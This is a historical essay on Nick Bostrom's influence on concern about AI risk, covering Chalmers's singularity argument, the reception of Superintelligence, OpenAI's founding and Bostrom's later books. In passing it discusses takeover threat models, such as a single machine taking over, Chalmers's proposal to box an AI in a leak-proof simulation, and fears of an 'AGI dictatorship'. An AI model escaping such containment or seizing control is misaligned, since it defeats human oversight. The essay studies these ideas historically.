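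The philosopher David Chalmers, known for his work on consciousness, gave a talk on the singularity at Yudkowsky's summit in 2009 and published it as "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in 2010. He reconstructed Good's argument in three steps: people will create AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI will lead to something more intelligent, and that in turn will lead to something far more intelligent. Each step holds only if no disaster, decision to stop or other obstacle prevents it. Chalmers also stated an assumption that Good had left out, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. He thought the most likely obstacle was that people or the machines would choose not to continue.

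Chalmers suggested testing an AI inside a simulated world from which no information could leak out, though he saw that such a machine would be useless. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published more than twenty replies to him in 2012, including ones by Daniel Dennett, Hanson and Kurzweil. So a leading philosopher had made the intelligence explosion a subject for academic debate four years before *Superintelligence*, though he then returned mostly to other work.

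Bostrom covered takeoff, goals, control and competition between projects in one book, which neither Legg nor Chalmers had tried to do. Other people could have written it. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, published in October 2013, warned the public about many of the same dangers. It attracted much less attention, although it appeared only nine months before Bostrom's book and is easier to read. This suggests that a clear account of the danger was not enough, and that it mattered who wrote and published it.

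### How people received *Superintelligence*

Bostrom told Khatchadourian that the subject had traditionally "been occupied by cranks", and that academics stayed away because they did not want to be confused with them. Harris describes a similar problem in writing on AI rights. Lawrence Solum's 1992 paper on whether an AI could become a legal person has 628 citations, compared with 78 for Lehman-Wilzig. Harris thinks this may be because Solum was a legal academic who published in a mainstream law review. Bostrom had similar advantages, with a post at Oxford and a book published by the university's press.

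Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September. It reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books for August. That was remarkable for a difficult book by a philosopher, but the list is much narrower than the paper's main bestseller lists.

Most reviewers in the press thought the subject deserved attention but had doubts about the details. The *Financial Times* complained of opaque language but agreed that society should start thinking about the values of future machines. *The Economist* found the book full of "speculations built upon plausible conjecture" and still recommended it. In *The Guardian*, Caspar Henderson noted that similar expectations had failed in the 1960s, but thought it unwise to dismiss the possibility.

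Some academics were harsher. John Searle argued in *The New York Review of Books* that computers have no beliefs or desires, and so no motive to kill anyone. This does not answer Bostrom, because a chess program needs no desires to beat its opponent. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a better objection in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He thought Bostrom exaggerated how hard it is to make a machine ethical, since one could pick certain admirable people, now dead, and tell it to do nothing they would have seriously disapproved of. A superintelligence could probably work out what those things are, but it is harder to give it the goal of avoiding them, and Davis said less about that.

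Famous readers did more than reviewers to spread the argument.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | Musk recommends the book on Twitter |
| January 2015 | Gates says he is concerned about superintelligence, and names Musk as someone he agrees with |
| February 2015 | Altman calls the book "the best thing I've seen" on the subject |
| March 2015 | Gates recommends the book at a conference in China |
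| October 2015 | Bostrom briefs a United Nations committee on future technologies |

These remarks are good evidence that the book reached powerful people, but weaker evidence that it changed their minds. Musk and Stephen Hawking, for instance, had voiced concern before it came out. Khatchadourian also found that the book had helped to polarise the debate, which made it difficult for researchers to publicly take a middle position.

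### The book and the founding of OpenAI

Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, praised *Superintelligence* in a blog post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later, on 25 May 2015, he wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In the email, which Tech Emails includes among the documents from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". In June he proposed that the mission should be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment".

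The book probably influenced Altman, since he had read it shortly before he proposed the project. A reader commenting on *openai email archives*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, wrote that Musk and Altman had both read the book and had each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. The reader gave no source for the meetings, but Musk and Bostrom both attended the Puerto Rico conference that January. But neither of Altman's two emails mentions Bostrom, and in May he gave competition with Google as his reason for the project.

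Much of the correspondence was public by the end of 2024, and Musk gave a similar reason under oath at the trial in the spring of 2026. He said he had asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By his account, Page replied that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* quotes Musk as saying this was the reason OpenAI exists. In AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), he says he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had all the money, computers and talent.

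Musk had an interest in telling the story this way, because he was accusing Altman of betraying a charitable mission. The judge remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described. The jury rejected his suit in May (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was not deciding where his fear of AI came from. Walter Isaacson, in his 2023 biography of Musk, traces that fear to a conversation with Demis Hassabis in 2012. Hassabis had spoken at Bostrom's Oxford conference the year before, but his co-founder Legg had been thinking about the danger since before then, so the concern Hassabis passed on to Musk may not have come from Bostrom.

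Other emails contain ideas that Bostrom had made familiar. In 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, in case of a "hard takeoff". In 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk they shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). But people in Yudkowsky's circle had used the phrase "hard takeoff" for years, and Cade had warned about a dictatorship in 1966.

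If *Superintelligence* helped to start OpenAI, Bostrom had reason to regret it. He had warned that competition would tempt developers to neglect safety, and OpenAI added another competitor. In a 2017 paper he argued that sharing AI research openly, as OpenAI then planned to do, could tighten the race and leave the leader less time for precautions. But a reader could also infer from his book that whoever built the first superintelligence might control the future, and so decide to try to build it first. Ough suggests that executives such as Altman might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly.

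### What citation counts can show

Harris searched the full text of 270 academic publications on the moral standing of machines and counted how many contained each author's name, excluding that author's own publications.

| Name | Publications containing it |
|---|---|
| Turing | 116 |
| Isaac Asimov | 71 |
| Bostrom | 71 |
| Kurzweil | 50 |
| Yudkowsky | 35 |
| Moravec | 28 |

Bostrom is named much more often than the other transhumanists and about as often as Asimov, a novelist who wrote about robots. But nobody checked the results by hand, and an author may cite Bostrom for his argument that we might be living in a simulation, or only to reject what he says about AI. Harris also found that transhumanist writers seem to have had little direct influence on the academic discussion of AI rights for some years, although people often cited them for other purposes.

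The counts cover a related subject, and no count can show what authors would have written if Bostrom had never published. Many would presumably have cited someone else for the same point. Harris mentions this possibility in a footnote and gives examples of researchers who discussed the moral standing of simulated beings before Bostrom or apparently without knowing his work.

### Creating posts for others

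Bostrom's institute employed people whose later work mattered to the whole field. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time there before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Owain Evans went on to develop a widely used test of whether AI systems answer truthfully, and Katja Grace began her surveys of AI researchers with him and others.

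It is hard to say how much of this depended on Bostrom's institute. Christiano and Leike wrote their 2017 paper on human feedback with researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, who had come to the subject by another route. Yudkowsky's institute had also been paying people to work on AI since 2000. Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked for Bostrom, told Ough that a large part of the Oxford research was poor and perhaps even harmful to understanding global risk. But before 2012, a young researcher who wanted to work on the danger at a major university had almost nowhere else to go, and giving such researchers a place to work seems to be the contribution of Bostrom's that would have been hardest to replace.

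### If Bostrom had done something else

There is a good case that concern about AI would have revived at about the same time without Bostrom. Several people who later became very influential had their own reasons to think about it. Eric Horvitz, who set up the AAAI panel in 2008, had been a friend of Good's. He told Khatchadourian that Good called many of his own ideas "partly baked", and that it was strange to see outsiders study Good's paper like a Bible. But Horvitz thought it useful to ask whether AI researchers could prevent a bad outcome. David McAllester, who led the panel's discussion of the long term, was uncomfortable claiming to be 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years.

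Stuart Russell had asked in his 1995 textbook what would happen if AI succeeded. Later he studied how physicists had reacted to the idea of nuclear energy. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper and thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk soon afterwards. Russell concluded that a breakthrough in AI could also come overnight. He could have drawn that conclusion without reading Bostrom, and the advances after 2012 would have made it seem urgent in any case.

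In 2002 Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as a likelier cause of sudden extinction than AI. Drexler had written a famous book about nanotechnology, the Foresight Institute had been preparing for it since 1986, and Joy had frightened many people about it. Yet the fear faded, apparently because nobody came close to building the technology. So Bostrom's concern and a dedicated institute were not enough to keep a danger in the news without technical progress. The comparison is imperfect because Bostrom never wrote a bestseller about nanotechnology, as he did about AI.

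There is also a strong case that the revival would have come later without Bostrom. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had explored questions about advanced AI in a short paper decades earlier and concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively. Without outside pressure, other researchers might well have done the same. Horvitz's panel was itself partly a response to such pressure. Bostrom and his colleagues were discussing the problem with the people who would build the systems in the years before deep learning made it seem practical.

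Ough believes that without Bostrom's institute, the world would still have invented the study of AI governance, but would have recognized the danger more slowly and had fewer trained people. This seems about right, although Ough is sympathetic to Bostrom. By 2023, ChatGPT would probably have alarmed the public and some leading scientists even if Bostrom had written nothing. But fewer researchers would already have been working on the problem, so his absence would probably have mattered most in the ten years before that.

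The concern might also have taken another form. If AI researchers such as Horvitz and Russell had led the revival, it might have begun with how to verify and control complicated software and moved on to the risk of human extinction later. If Yudkowsky had remained its main voice, universities might have ignored it for longer. Seth Baum, who directs an institute that studies global catastrophes, told Ough that Bostrom's picture of a single machine taking over now looks outdated, because AI seems to be developing into many separate systems. But he added that the technology might still change direction, and that calling the forecast a mistake would be a little harsh. A revival with other leaders might have paid more attention to many competing systems from the start.

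### What Bostrom says now

Bostrom makes no great claims for himself. In 2024 he told Ough that it was too early to say whether his institute had been a success, and compared the question to asking whether the French Revolution was good or bad. He did think the institute had helped people reflect on these matters sooner. He also said he was more aware than before of how much people still do not know, and that something they have yet to learn could completely change the overall picture.

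In 2024 Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, a book about what life might be like if superintelligence goes well. Some readers took it as a sign that he had become more optimistic. He denied this, saying there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking. He explained that describing the risks had seemed urgent when he wrote *Superintelligence*, and that he now wanted to describe the possible benefits as well.

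In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026), Bostrom considered what would be best for people already alive. He argued that building superintelligence is more like a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence that ended ageing would give them 1,400. If they only want to live as long as possible and must choose between having it now or never, they should accept any risk of death below about 97%.

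Bostrom also accounts for the option of waiting to make the technology safer. In many of his calculations, the best course is to develop it quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. But he deliberately leaves out future generations, whose lives were the reason he gave in 2003 for putting safety before speed.
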